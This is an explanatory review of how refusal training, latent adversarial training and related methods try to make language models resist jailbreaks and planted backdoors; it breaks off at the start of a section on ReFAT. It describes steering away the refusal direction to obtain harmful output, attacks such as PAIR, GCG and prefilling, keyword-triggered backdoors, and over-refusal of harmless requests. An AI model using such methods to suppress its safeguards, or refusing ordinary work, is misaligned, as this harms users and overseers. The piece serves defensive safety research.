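# Can Safety Training Cover Internal States That Prompts Rarely Reach?

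## How refusal training works and where it leaves gaps

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones. Developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal, and adjust the model until it produces the refusal. No collection can include every way to phrase a request, and each phrasing produces its own pattern of numbers inside the model. A model that refuses a plain request will sometimes answer the same request reworded. Some researchers try to close these gaps by training on more varied text, and others by working directly on the numbers inside the model. They disagree about which of these patterns training needs to cover.

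### From text to hidden states

A language model does not work on letters. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and looks up a vector for each one: an ordered row of numbers, a few thousand long in a mid-sized model. This starting vector is the token's embedding. The model then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the work of one layer in two lines:

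$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)})$$

$$x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

Here $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for token number $i$ as it enters layer $l$. The attention part (Attn) brings in information from that token and the ones before it, and then the MLP, a small network, processes that token's vector alone. Each adds its result to the vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer a hidden state or activation. After the last layer, the model turns the final state into a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

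A chatbot puts the user's message inside a template whose last few tokens mark the end of the request and the start of the answer. The hidden states at those tokens can contain information from the whole request, so Arditi and colleagues look there for what determines whether the model answers or refuses.

### What refusal training changes

Training alters the weights, the stored numbers that determine what each layer computes. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, describe a typical research recipe. They had one language model write harmful requests, a second write compliant answers, and a third write refusals. Each training example therefore holds a request $x$, a harmful answer $y_{harm}$ and a refusal $y_{ref}$. The loss, which is the score that training pushes down, has a "toward" term that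 falls as the refusal becomes more probable and an "away" term that falls as the harmful answer becomes less so. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, use a simple version, which looks like this once one leaves out a disturbance that they add to $x$:

$$L = \log p(y_{harm} \mid x) - \log p(y_{ref} \mid x)$$

An optimiser repeatedly calculates how $L$ would change with each weight and adjusts all the weights slightly to lower $L$. On its own, this could produce a model that refuses everything, so developers add a retain set of harmless conversations on which the model has to keep its old behaviour.

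$L$ has no term for requests outside the collection. Refusal still spreads to new requests because the same weights process all text, but nobody specifies how far. Sheshadri and colleagues tested Llama-2 7B Chat, a small, safety-trained open model from Meta. In their tests, the model never gave a harmful answer to a plain harmful request. Attacks succeeded 17.7% of the time when a second language model kept rewording the requests (an attack called PAIR), and 27.7% of the time when the attacker supplied the opening words of the answer. They also cite work that likens fine-tuning to a "wrapper" around abilities that stay much as they were. If that is right, the harmful answer is still available inside the model, and a request can obtain it by leading to an internal state where the wrapper fails.

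### Three kinds of internal state

A hidden state is a list of numbers that give the coordinates of a point. Representation space consists of all such points, including any that no text produces.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy case of a language with only three tokens, a, b and c, which allows twelve prompts of one or two tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that in a standard model with randomly drawn starting weights, different prompts produce different final-token states with probability one, and that ordinary training preserves this. The twelve prompts therefore give twelve distinct points in the model's state space.

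Suppose refusal training used three of the twelve prompts. The loss acts directly on the states those three produce. The other nine produce states that anyone could reach by typing the right text, though perhaps nobody ever has. All remaining points in the space are off-prompt states, which no text produces. The model enters one only if somebody alters its internals or feeds it something other than text.

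Real models differ from the toy model in scale. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ different strings of twenty tokens, but these still map to a finite number of points in a continuous space. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, call everything between those points "holes". By this strict definition, nearly all of representation space is off-prompt.

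The phrase "states that prompts rarely reach" can refer to two kinds of state. Some are rare because few people write the prompts that produce them, such as requests in an obscure dialect. Others, called off-prompt states, can't be produced by any prompt. Much of the dispute over covering internal states depends on which kind a writer means. A company that offers its model only through a text box may decide that it doesn't need to address off-prompt states, but a company that publishes its weights lets anyone who downloads them produce those states.

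Under a strict definition, a state counts as off-prompt even if it differs from a reachable one only in the eighth decimal place, although the model would very probably behave the same way in both. We therefore learn little from knowing that a state is off-prompt unless we also know how far it is from the nearest reachable state.

### The refusal direction and steering

Arditi and colleagues looked for a representation of refusal in this geometry. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a model, averaged the hidden states of each group, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. This gave a vector, $r$, that points from "typical harmless request" to "typical harmful request". They computed one such vector for each combination of layer and closing token of the template. The refusal direction is the one that controlled refusal best on a separate set of instructions.

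Steering means adding a chosen vector to a model's hidden states while it runs. Adding the refusal direction $r$ to a state $x$ gives $x' = x + r$. Removing it deletes the part of the state that lies along $r$, which gives $x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\mathsf{T}}x$, where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length one. For example, if a state were (3, 4) and the refusal direction ran along the first axis, removal would give (0, 4), and adding a refusal vector of length two would give (5, 4).

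When Arditi and colleagues removed the direction from Llama-3 8B Instruct, it wrote a defamatory article claiming that a U.S. president is addicted to heroin, a request it normally refuses. Gemma 7B normally lists the health benefits of yoga when asked, but when they added the direction, it refused on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. They found the same pattern in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

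Later work has found more than one direction that controls refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for eleven sets of requests, including hate speech, questions too vague to answer and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between two directions (1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular) was typically between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet adding any of the eleven raised refusal in much the same way, with differences mostly in the wording of the refusal. Removing a direction had less uniform effects. Without the safety direction, the model stopped making most safety refusals but still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the vague or unsupported requests. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark of model safety across languages, reviews two further findings from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues reported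 that cones of directions can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, so an attack can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

For what follows, the practical result of 2024 survives these corrections. A small, well-chosen change to hidden states can switch safety refusals off.

### What the measures count

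Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Arditi and colleagues measured it on 159 requests from the HarmBench test set, using a version of Llama-2 7B whose weights could no longer express the refusal direction. The rate was 22.6% with the model's default system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) and 79.9% without it. The model and the attack were the same in both runs, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the set-up.

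The measured attack success rate also depends on how answers are judged. The crudest method counts any answer containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, and it doesn't distinguish harmful answers from useless ones. Most researchers therefore have another language model grade the answers. Sheshadri and colleagues checked their grader by hand and estimated that in some cases most of the attacks it marked as successful had failed, so the 17.7% and 27.7% above may be too high.

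Over-refusal, the opposite error, is declining a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. A model that won't explain how to kill a frozen computer program is over-refusing, as Gemma was when it refused the yoga request. Joad and colleagues define the refusal rate as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and the over-refusal rate as the share of harmless requests that it refuses. A model that declines 5 of 100 harmless requests has an over-refusal rate of 5%. Some papers instead report the share of harmless requests that the model doesn't refuse, and call it compliance. Both rates are necessary because a model that refuses everything has a perfect refusal rate. When Joad and colleagues steered models, the two rates rose together.

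Coverage is the share of a stated set of inputs or hidden states on which the model still refuses harmful requests. The set must be stated because it determines how we measure coverage. We can count refusals across the twelve toy prompts, but we have to sample from all requests in English. For off-prompt states, the figure depends on how we choose the points.

### Adversarial training as a two-step game

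The oldest remedy for gaps is to go looking for them. Adversarial training alternates two steps: find the input on which the model does worst, then train the model on it. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, give the standard form:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i + \delta_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

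Here $f$ is the part of the model that turns the input into hidden states, and $g$ is the part that turns hidden states into an output. The inner step (max) keeps the weights $\theta$ fixed and searches for the disturbance $\delta_i$ that most increases the loss on example $i$. The outer step (min) then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the right output $y_i$ despite this disturbance. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest disturbance allowed.

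This works smoothly for images, because a pixel can become slightly brighter and calculus gives the direction in which to change it. Text has no such in-between values. No token lies a third of the way from "bomb" to "cake", so a program has to try whole substitutions, run the model on them and keep the best. The number of possible strings also grows exponentially with length. In the comparison by Sheshadri and colleagues, R2D2, a method that searches for adversarial text during training, used 6,558 times as many passes through the model as plain refusal training, while methods that disturbed embeddings or hidden states used 9 times as many. Machine time differed less, but R2D2 still needed about 36 times the GPU hours of the hidden-state method, which is a lot of computing for one round of safety training.

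People can also search for failures. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) describes a project that gave human adversaries a software tool for finding them in a filter meant to block text about injuries. Casper and colleagues note that the trained filter remained somewhat vulnerable even to the kind of attack used to train it.

Hu and colleagues attribute the problem to the sum over $i$, which runs over the training examples. Adversarial training can go wrong when the inner search misses the worst disturbance near an example, or when the examples themselves represent natural language badly. Researchers have worked hard on the inner search, but improving it does little for a request that isn't near any example. Hu and colleagues use this to explain why adversarially trained models still fail when someone puts a request in the past tense or translates it.

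### Adversaries inside the model

The idea of an adversary that acts on something other than finished text came from a longer-term concern. Around 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was asking how to rule out rare but catastrophic behaviour in very capable systems. His standard example is a model that behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. An adversary could understand this model perfectly and still be unable to write the input that triggers the bad behaviour, but that input might still appear after deployment.

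Christiano's answer was to relax the adversary's task, an idea Evan Hubinger develops in a 2019 post, *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. The adversary only has to describe a dangerous input, not produce one. The post calls such a description a pseudo-input, for example "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Christiano set two conditions. If the model misbehaves on some pseudo-input, the adversary should find it easily, and a good model should be able to behave acceptably on all pseudo-inputs without much difficulty. These conditions conflict, because the more freely the adversary can describe inputs, the more absurd the situations a good model has to handle. Hubinger proposed weighting each description by how likely it is to come true in deployment, which avoids a rule about which descriptions are allowed but requires probabilities that are difficult to estimate.

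Christiano had also suggested giving the adversary control over part of the model's internal computation. Adam Jermyn proposed a concrete procedure for this in a 2022 post, *Latent Adversarial Training*. He calls the model being trained the Agent and the adversary, an algorithm that edits the Agent's activations, the Surgeon. The Surgeon looks for edits that make the Agent do badly, which can be as simple as adding 5 to one neuron's activation, and the Agent is then trained to be robust to them. In the RSA-2048 case, the Surgeon doesn't have to find the factors, because it can directly make the change in activations that the factors would have caused.

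Jermyn noted that an unrestricted Surgeon always wins. It can make a model print the word "kill" by pushing the last layer straight towards that word, which teaches the Agent nothing useful. The post therefore suggests keeping the Surgeon away from the final layers, letting it change perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and capping the size of each change. A commenter pointed out that if the switch flips only at a very large value, a capped Surgeon would need small upstream edits that add up to that value, and finding them might be as hard as factoring the number. The cap is another perturbation budget, with no obviously right size. Too small a cap leaves the failure hidden, but raising it too far produces states that have little to do with anything the model would meet.

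Casper and colleagues wrote the procedure as a change to the two-step game. The disturbance moves from the input to the hidden state:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Hidden states vary continuously, so the search can use calculus again. It can also reach states that no real input produces. Casper and colleagues consider the method promising for this reason, because a developer doesn't need to find the dangerous input first. They clip each disturbed value to the range seen in the undisturbed batch to keep the search out of irrelevant parts of the space. They assume the attacker cannot change hidden states, and disturb those states in training as a stand-in for jailbreaks and other inputs that nobody has thought of yet.

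## The case for training against disturbed hidden states

People can word a harmful request in countless ways, but a model that understands all the wordings as the same request has to represent them similarly somewhere. The case for latent adversarial training (LAT), the two-step game played on hidden states, rests on this similarity. A model uses far fewer features for its task than there are possible inputs, and Casper and colleagues argue that the representation of text becomes more compressed, abstract and structured as it passes through the layers. Like Jermyn's Surgeon, the adversary can directly produce the state that a dangerous string would cause. If the model learns to refuse in that state, it should also refuse every string that leads to the same state or a nearby one, including strings that nobody has found.

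Casper and colleagues also call attacks on hidden states a relaxation of attacks on text, in the spirit of Christiano's relaxed adversary. An adversary with enough freedom to alter hidden states can reproduce the effect of any change in wording, so a model that withstands it also withstands attacks on text. They suggest that this could support stronger assurances in high-stakes uses. However, the inference holds only if the adversary has that much freedom, and developers have to limit the adversary to get a usable model.

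### One round of training

The developer picks the layer that divides the model into its lower part $f$ and its upper part $g$. The adversary then searches for a disturbance $\delta$ within the budget $\epsilon$ by a method called projected gradient descent. It runs $g$ on $f(x)+\delta$, calculates how its own loss would change with each coordinate of $\delta$, and takes a small step in the direction that lowers this loss fastest. If $\delta$ has become longer than $\epsilon$, the adversary shrinks it back to that length. One step looks like this, with $\alpha$ for the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ for the shrinking:

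$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta - \alpha \nabla_\delta L_{attack}\big)$$

After ten or twenty such steps, the disturbance stays fixed and the optimiser changes the weights so that the model gives the right answer despite it. The next round begins with new requests.

In the untargeted form, which Casper and colleagues use, the adversary tries to make the model wrong in any way it can, so $L_{attack}$ is $-L$, the training loss with its sign reversed. This requires no examples of bad behaviour, which suits a developer who doesn't know what might go wrong. But a model can be wrong in many harmless ways, such as printing nonsense, and the adversary may cause those errors instead of harmful ones.

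Sheshadri and colleagues therefore give the adversary a target. Write $p_\delta(y)$ for the probability of answer $y$ while the disturbance is in place. The adversary lowers

$$L_{attack} = -\log p_\delta(y_{harm}) - \log\big(1 - p_\delta(y_{ref})\big)$$

which moves the model towards a particular harmful answer and away from the refusal. Training then lowers the same expression with the two answers swapped:

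$$L_{defense} = -\log p_\delta(y_{ref}) - \log\big(1 - p_\delta(y_{harm})\big)$$

The full loss is $L_{defense} + L_{benign}$, where $L_{benign}$ is computed on the retain set, always without a disturbance. Sheshadri and colleagues tried two versions of $L_{benign}$. One rewards the model for reproducing good answers to harmless requests. The other penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions and those of the original model. The divergence penalty generally gave them better results, and it may be safer when the harmless answers in the dataset are worse than the model's own.

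On Llama-3 8B, untargeted LAT did about as well as targeted LAT, or slightly worse, against most attacks. It did much worse against prefilling, where the attacker supplies the opening words of the answer, and against GCG, which appends an optimised string of tokens to the request. Both attacks are designed to make the model start a compliant answer, which is also what the targeted adversary tries to do during training.

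### A refusal margin, worked out

A small example shows what the training is meant to prevent. Suppose the upper part of the model reduces to one refusal score, $w \cdot h + b$, and the model refuses whenever the score is positive. Let $w = (3, 4)$, and let a harmful request produce a state $h$ with a score of 4, so the model refuses. A disturbance $\delta$ of length $\epsilon = 1$ changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$, which is most negative when $\delta$ points directly against $w$, at $\delta = (-0.6, -0.8)$. The change is then $-1.8 - 3.2 = -5$, so the score falls to $-1$ and the model complies.

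The worst possible change in the score is always $\epsilon$ times the length of $w$, here $1 \times 5 = 5$. The score at $h$ therefore has to exceed 5 for the refusal to survive every disturbance in the ball.

Suppose rewording the request produces a state that differs from $h$ by $(-0.5, -0.7)$. The new state is within distance 1 of $h$. The score drops by 4.3 to $-0.3$, so the rewording works as a jailbreak. If LAT had first raised the score at $h$ to 5.1, the reworded request would score 0.8 and the model would refuse it, even though the rewording was never in the training data. The model would also refuse any other prompt whose state falls inside the ball.

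Doubling $w$ and $b$ doesn't help, because the score rises to 8 but the worst change also doubles, to 10. The distance from $h$ to the boundary where the score is zero has to be more than 1, and it starts at $4/5 = 0.8$. Training can increase it by raising $b$, by turning $w$, or by changing earlier layers so that harmful requests land further from the boundary. Raising $b$ is crude because it also raises the score of every harmless request. A yoga question that used to score $-1$ gets a refusal once $b$ has gone up by more than 1, which the benign term is meant to discourage.

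The disturbance has to come from an adversary because a random one would barely move the score in this example. The hidden states of Llama-2 7B have 4,096 coordinates, and in a space that large a random direction is nearly perpendicular to $w$. A random disturbance of length 1 would typically move the score by only about $5/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.08. Casper and colleagues compared LAT with random disturbances as a control, and LAT usually gave a better trade-off between robustness and ordinary performance.

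The upper part of a real network isn't linear, and projected gradient descent finds a bad disturbance without proving that it is the worst one. So a model can handle every disturbance it meets in training and still fail at another point within $\epsilon$ of a training prompt's hidden state.

### Which layers and which tokens

Theory offers little help in choosing where to disturb the model, so researchers have mostly relied on experiments. Casper and colleagues tested different layers and chose an early one in transformers, such as layer 4 of 32 in Llama-2 7B. They found that disturbing the residual stream worked better than disturbing the intermediate vectors inside attention. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results by disturbing several layers at once, each with its own budget, and spaced them through the network at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30.

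They disturb only the states at the tokens of the request because the adversary and the model work with different answers. The adversary computes its disturbance while the model processes the harmful answer, but the model then trains on the refusal. A disturbance fitted to the tokens of one answer would have no meaning at the same positions in the other.

This restriction also addresses part of Adam Jermyn's worry that an adversary near the output can simply make the model say a given word. Layer 30 is close to the output, so a disturbance there at the last token of the request can still affect the first word of the answer almost directly. But it can affect later words only through attention in the few remaining layers.

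### Results against jailbreaks

In the first tests of LAT on unforeseen failures, the results were strongest for images. Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in an image classifier. A backdoor is a hidden rule, planted through doctored training data, that changes a model's behaviour when a certain trigger appears. They then trained the classifier further on clean pictures and tested it with the triggers and with 18 kinds of attack absent from training. On the unseen attacks, LAT improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness 68% more than adversarial training on the pictures did. For a classifier of violent text, the advantage was only about 1%. With Llama-2 7B, LAT was better at removing planted backdoors with one dataset and worse with another. They didn't test jailbreaks, so their results provide little evidence about refusal.

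Sheshadri and colleagues ran that test. On Llama-2, they compared plain refusal training with versions that added R2D2 (which searches for adversarial text), disturbed embeddings, or both disturbed embeddings and disturbed hidden states. The last version resisted attacks best on average. It matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, with a small fraction of the compute. In a talk, *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Casper said it used 35 to 750 times less compute, depending on how one counts.

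They ran six attacks on Llama-3 8B. The table gives the share that succeeded against the original model, the model after plain refusal training, and the model after refusal training with disturbed embeddings and hidden states.

| Attack | Original | Refusal training | With disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR (a model rewords the request) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
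| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt (a search over tokens) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot (many sample exchanges) with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Much of the improvement came from refusal training alone. The exception was PAIR, an attack that rewords requests. More refusal training made PAIR succeed more often, and only adding the disturbances brought its success rate below the starting level. LAT is meant to close this kind of gap, since a reworded request should produce a hidden state near the one produced by the original.

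The Llama-3 test doesn't separate the effect of disturbing hidden states from that of disturbing embeddings, because the last column includes both. On Llama-2, disturbing embeddings alone cut PAIR's success rate from 17.7% to 3.0% and prefilling's from 27.7% to 4.3%, so disturbing hidden states could add fairly little against these attacks. When Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the evaluation with a different grader, PAIR's success rate against the original Llama-3 rose from 8.9% to 54.0%, though the ranking of the methods stayed much the same. Testing by hand, they still found prompts that jailbroke the trained model, including one framed as a question about school history.

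### Backdoors whose trigger nobody knows

Backdoors are a stricter test of the central claim than jailbreaks, because the developer can't write the triggering input without knowing the trigger. They are a small-scale version of Paul Christiano's RSA-2048 case. Earlier work at Anthropic on "sleeper agents", models with deliberately planted backdoors, found that ordinary adversarial training could even strengthen a backdoor.

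Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that Rando and colleagues had trained to give harmful help whenever a secret keyword appeared. On each model, they compared direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with DPO plus LAT. In the main condition, the keyword never appeared in training. A separate model then scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores.

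DPO alone achieved little. For one keyword, the score with the keyword present rose from $-12.9$ to $-8.7$ with DPO and to 2.7 with LAT. For another, it rose only from $-4.6$ to $-4.3$ with DPO, but reached 0.0 with LAT. That second model scored about 3.9 without the keyword, so LAT had greatly weakened the backdoor but not removed it. When training used a red team's approximate guesses at the keyword, the LAT scores improved a little further in the cases where both figures are available. Training did no substantial harm to behaviour without the keyword.

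In the talk, Casper called the results about as encouraging as they could be for LAT as an answer to the sleeper-agent problem. But they depend on the developer knowing roughly what the backdoor did. The adversary didn't have access to the trigger, but its targets were harmful answers from a separate dataset, similar to the behavior the backdoor produced. A backdoor that made a model leak passwords or insert faults into code would require other targets, which a developer might not think of. Untargeted LAT would avoid this problem, but its results on planted backdoors in language models have been mixed, as described above.

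Sheshadri and colleagues hope that LAT does more than hide harmful abilities. In their unlearning experiments, they trained models to lose knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks, then retrained them on two examples of the forgotten material. This recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost performance when the unlearning had not used LAT, and 59.9% when it had. LAT seems to hide the knowledge more thoroughly, but much of it could still be recovered.

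### Disturbing the embeddings instead

The simplest place for an adversary to act is on the first hidden states, the embeddings of the input tokens. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues tested whether training against attacks there also protects against attacks written as text. The adversary adds a vector $\delta_i$ to each token's embedding and adjusts these vectors over ten steps to make a harmful answer more likely. In most of their models, each vector's length is at most 5 to 10% of the average embedding's length. They then train the model to refuse despite the added vectors.

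One version, CAT, adds ordinary conversations to keep the model helpful. The other, CAPO, doesn't use them. It compares how far the model has moved from the original model on the refusal and on the harmful answer, and aims for a fixed gap between the two. Widening the gap beyond that target raises the loss, which discourages the model from refusing everything.

One update took 3.2 seconds with either CAT or CAPO and about 1,568 seconds with R2D2. Over a whole training run, R2D2 needed at least 299 times as much computation. Against the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-Mini, GCG initially succeeded on 25% of requests and PAIR on 40%. CAPO lowered both rates to zero, while CAT lowered GCG's to 5% and left PAIR's at 40%. On Mistral 7B, PAIR's rate fell from 90% to 77.5% with CAT and to 7.5% with CAPO, so the choice of loss mattered about as much as disturbing the embeddings. Each rate comes from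 only 40 requests, so a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

As a control, Xhonneux and colleagues gave Gemma 2B the same training without the disturbance, and it became no more robust. Across different versions of Gemma, they also found a correlation of 0.99 between resistance to embedding attacks and resistance to GCG. Together with the reported p-value of 0.0075, this implies a sample of only four models. The correlation is decent evidence that the two kinds of robustness rise together as $\epsilon$ grows in one small model, but it supports little beyond that.

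### Why a disturbed embedding protects against text

None of this explains why this training works against an attacker who swaps whole tokens, when the training adversary instead shifts vectors slightly, to points that don't correspond to any token. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) gives the first mathematical explanation.

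They study a much simpler machine, a transformer with one linear attention layer. Its prompt contains $N$ worked examples of a linear regression problem, each a vector with its answer, and it has to predict the answer for a new vector. An embedding matrix first transforms every vector. During training, the adversary may move each embedded example by up to $\epsilon$. At test time, the attacker changes the last $M$ examples in their original form, before embedding, by up to $\rho$ each. Fu and Wang prove that the expected error under attack is at most

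$$\mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4}\right) + \mathcal{O}(1)$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, the factors by which it stretches space in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. The training budget $\epsilon$ appears only in the denominator. If $\sigma_{\min}$ is 1 and the embedding matrix stays the same, raising $\epsilon$ from 0 to 2 divides the first term by 17.

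A change of length $\rho$ to an input moves its embedding by at most $\sigma_{\max}\rho$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest stretching factor. A ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the embedding therefore contains the embedding of every input changed by a length of at most $\epsilon/\sigma_{\max}$. A model that handles the whole ball also handles those changed inputs, although most points in the ball correspond to no change that the attacker would make.

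This machine differs considerably from a chatbot. Its inputs are continuous vectors, so the proof doesn't address the gap between tokens that made the question puzzling. The theorem gives only an upper bound on the error, so the actual error may not fall as $\epsilon$ rises, and the second term of the bound doesn't shrink with $\epsilon$. Fu and Wang also replace the original training problem with an easier one that bounds it.

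They predicted from the formula that an embedding matrix with neither very large nor very small singular values should make a model more robust. To test this, they added a penalty on the spread of these values to CAT and tried it on six models. On Llama-2 7B, GCG's success rate fell from 23.6% with CAT to 15.6%, and PAIR's fell from 13.4% to 4.6%. On Vicuna 7B, PAIR's success rate rose from 7.8% to 16.0%, though the model kept more of its usefulness. Changing the weight of the penalty made surprisingly little difference, which they attributed to the optimiser. Since $\epsilon$ was 0.05 throughout, these experiments don't test the prediction about $\epsilon$. Better support for that prediction comes from the sweep by Xhonneux and colleagues, in which larger budgets gave more robust but less capable models.

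### Training on personality statements

If disturbed states stand for inputs that nobody has listed, perhaps the training text doesn't need to mention harm. Le, Williams-King and colleagues tried this in *Latent Personality Alignment* (May 2026). They used 66 short statements like those in personality questionnaires. The model had to agree with 45 about traits such as conscientiousness and agreeableness, and disagree with 21 about undesirable traits such as malice. They trained it to hold its position while an adversary disturbed its hidden states to produce the opposite answer. The reasoning is that a language model can play many characters, and that making one decent character hard to dislodge should block every sort of harmful behaviour.

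On Llama-3 8B, the success rate fell from 17% to 5% for direct requests, from 27% to zero for GCG and from 25% to 3% for PAIR. LAT on harmful requests did only slightly better. On six other collections of harmful requests, the average error rate fell from 6.9% to 2.6%. On Llama-2 7B, GCG's success rate fell only from 40% to 34%, while ordinary LAT reduced it to zero. A variant that allowed more damage to the model's abilities lowered it to 16%.

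To check that the traits mattered, Le and colleagues reversed them, training the model to agree with the bad ones. TAP, an attack that tries branching sequences of rewordings, succeeded 38% of the time against this model, compared with 26% against the original model and 6% against the model trained without the reversal.

In a July follow-up, *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) kept only the undesirable statements and moved to Qwen3 8B. Attack success dropped to nearly zero in 30 training steps. They also trained Mistral 7B, which has much weaker safety training, for eight steps with the same settings. Success rates fell from 78% to 3% for GCG, an attack that searches over tokens, but only from 73% to 25% for PAIR and from 79% to 33% for direct harmful requests.

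These models may simply refuse more of everything, since their training consists of rejecting statements. Le and colleagues reported that their model refused 97.3% of a set of harmless prompts designed to look harmful, barely less than the 99.6% for ordinary LAT. The results were better on Qwen3, where the original model refused 53%, rising to 66% after personality training and 99% after LAT. So general reluctance accounts for part of the effect, and its share seems to vary between models and versions of the method. The training prompt also included a sentence that allowed the model to refuse in set words. When Merzouk and colleagues removed that sentence and retrained, direct requests still succeeded only 4% of the time.

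In their other controls, training on reversed, shuffled or irrelevant traits could also eventually lower attack success, but it severely reduced the model's ability. The drop in attack success fits poorly with the earlier finding that reversed traits make a model less safe. It suggests that enough adversarial pressure on hidden states makes a model hard to jailbreak almost regardless of the training text, and that well-chosen statements mainly limit the loss of ability. Merzouk and colleagues suspect that disagreeing with a bad trait and refusing a harmful request share internal structure. They call this an interpretation, and it has not yet been tested directly by comparing the model's internal directions for the two behaviors.

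### Tuning, scale and the size of the ball

LAT's own developers have reported that it is fiddly to use. Casper and colleagues found it less predictable than adversarial training on inputs, sensitive to the choice of layer, and hard to give a principled budget. In some configurations it entrenched the backdoor they were trying to remove. Sheshadri and colleagues add that the dataset matters and that training can become unstable. Later results are more reassuring. Merzouk and colleagues found that attack success kept falling as $\epsilon$ grew, with little further gain beyond $\epsilon = 1$. They used 6, and reused it on two other models without adjustment. When they disturbed one layer at a time, layers 8 to 16 worked best. A budget is much easier to choose when nearby values give similar results, although this finding comes from personality statements and may not hold for ordinary LAT.

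All these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, far smaller than the systems most people use. Xhonneux and colleagues lacked the computing power to try a 70-billion-parameter model, and nobody in this line of work has shown whether the required budget or the number of examples grows with model size. Larger models could have more orderly representations, which would help, but they could also have more ways to reach the same harmful answer.

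A fundamental objection, which Hu and colleagues make about adversarial training in general, is that a harmful request can land far from every training example, and so outside every ball of radius $\epsilon$. In the worked example, a request at distance 3 from $h$ could score as low as $4 - 15 = -11$, and a margin built for distance 1 would not prevent this. Raising $\epsilon$ to 3 would require a score above 15 at $h$, and the larger ball might also contain the states of harmless requests.

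Xhonneux and colleagues saw a similar problem when they chatted with their trained models, which refused harmful commands but accepted the same requests when phrased politely. Nearly all the harmful requests in the training data were commands, such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions", so polite phrasing had apparently moved the requests outside the region that training covered. Le's personality training shows that protection can extend well beyond the training text, but not why, and a developer can't easily tell in advance which distant requests it will cover.

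One response is to disturb the hidden states produced by a wider range of prompts. In *MULBERE*, Dunca, Sharma and colleagues extended targeted LAT to other languages. They built a set of jailbreak prompts in languages with large, medium and small amounts of available text, then disturbed the hidden states those prompts produce. This requires some of the input collection that LAT was supposed to make unnecessary.

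Another response is to change the ball's shape. Hidden states vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, so a round ball allows large changes that real text never produces and may exclude changes that real text often produces. Sheshadri and colleagues call the round ball "arguably unnatural". In one unlearning experiment, they stretched it to match how the states naturally vary and also restricted which weight changes training could make. The model lost less of the knowledge they wanted to remove but kept more of its other abilities.

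## The case for disturbing only the directions that control refusal

Latent adversarial training searches a whole ball of disturbances around each hidden state. When that state has 4,096 coordinates, most of the ball probably has little to do with refusal. In the worked example above, the worst disturbance pointed directly against $w$, the vector that determines the refusal score, so anyone who already knew $w$ could have found it without a search. The refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found is an estimate of such a vector, and computing it takes only two averages and a subtraction. If successful attacks mostly act along that direction, a developer can remove it during training instead of searching the whole ball.

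In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a method called ReFAT. They argue that very different jailbreaks all work by suppressing the refusal direction, and that removing that direction is close to the worst change an adversary could make to a hidden state.

### ReFAT step by step

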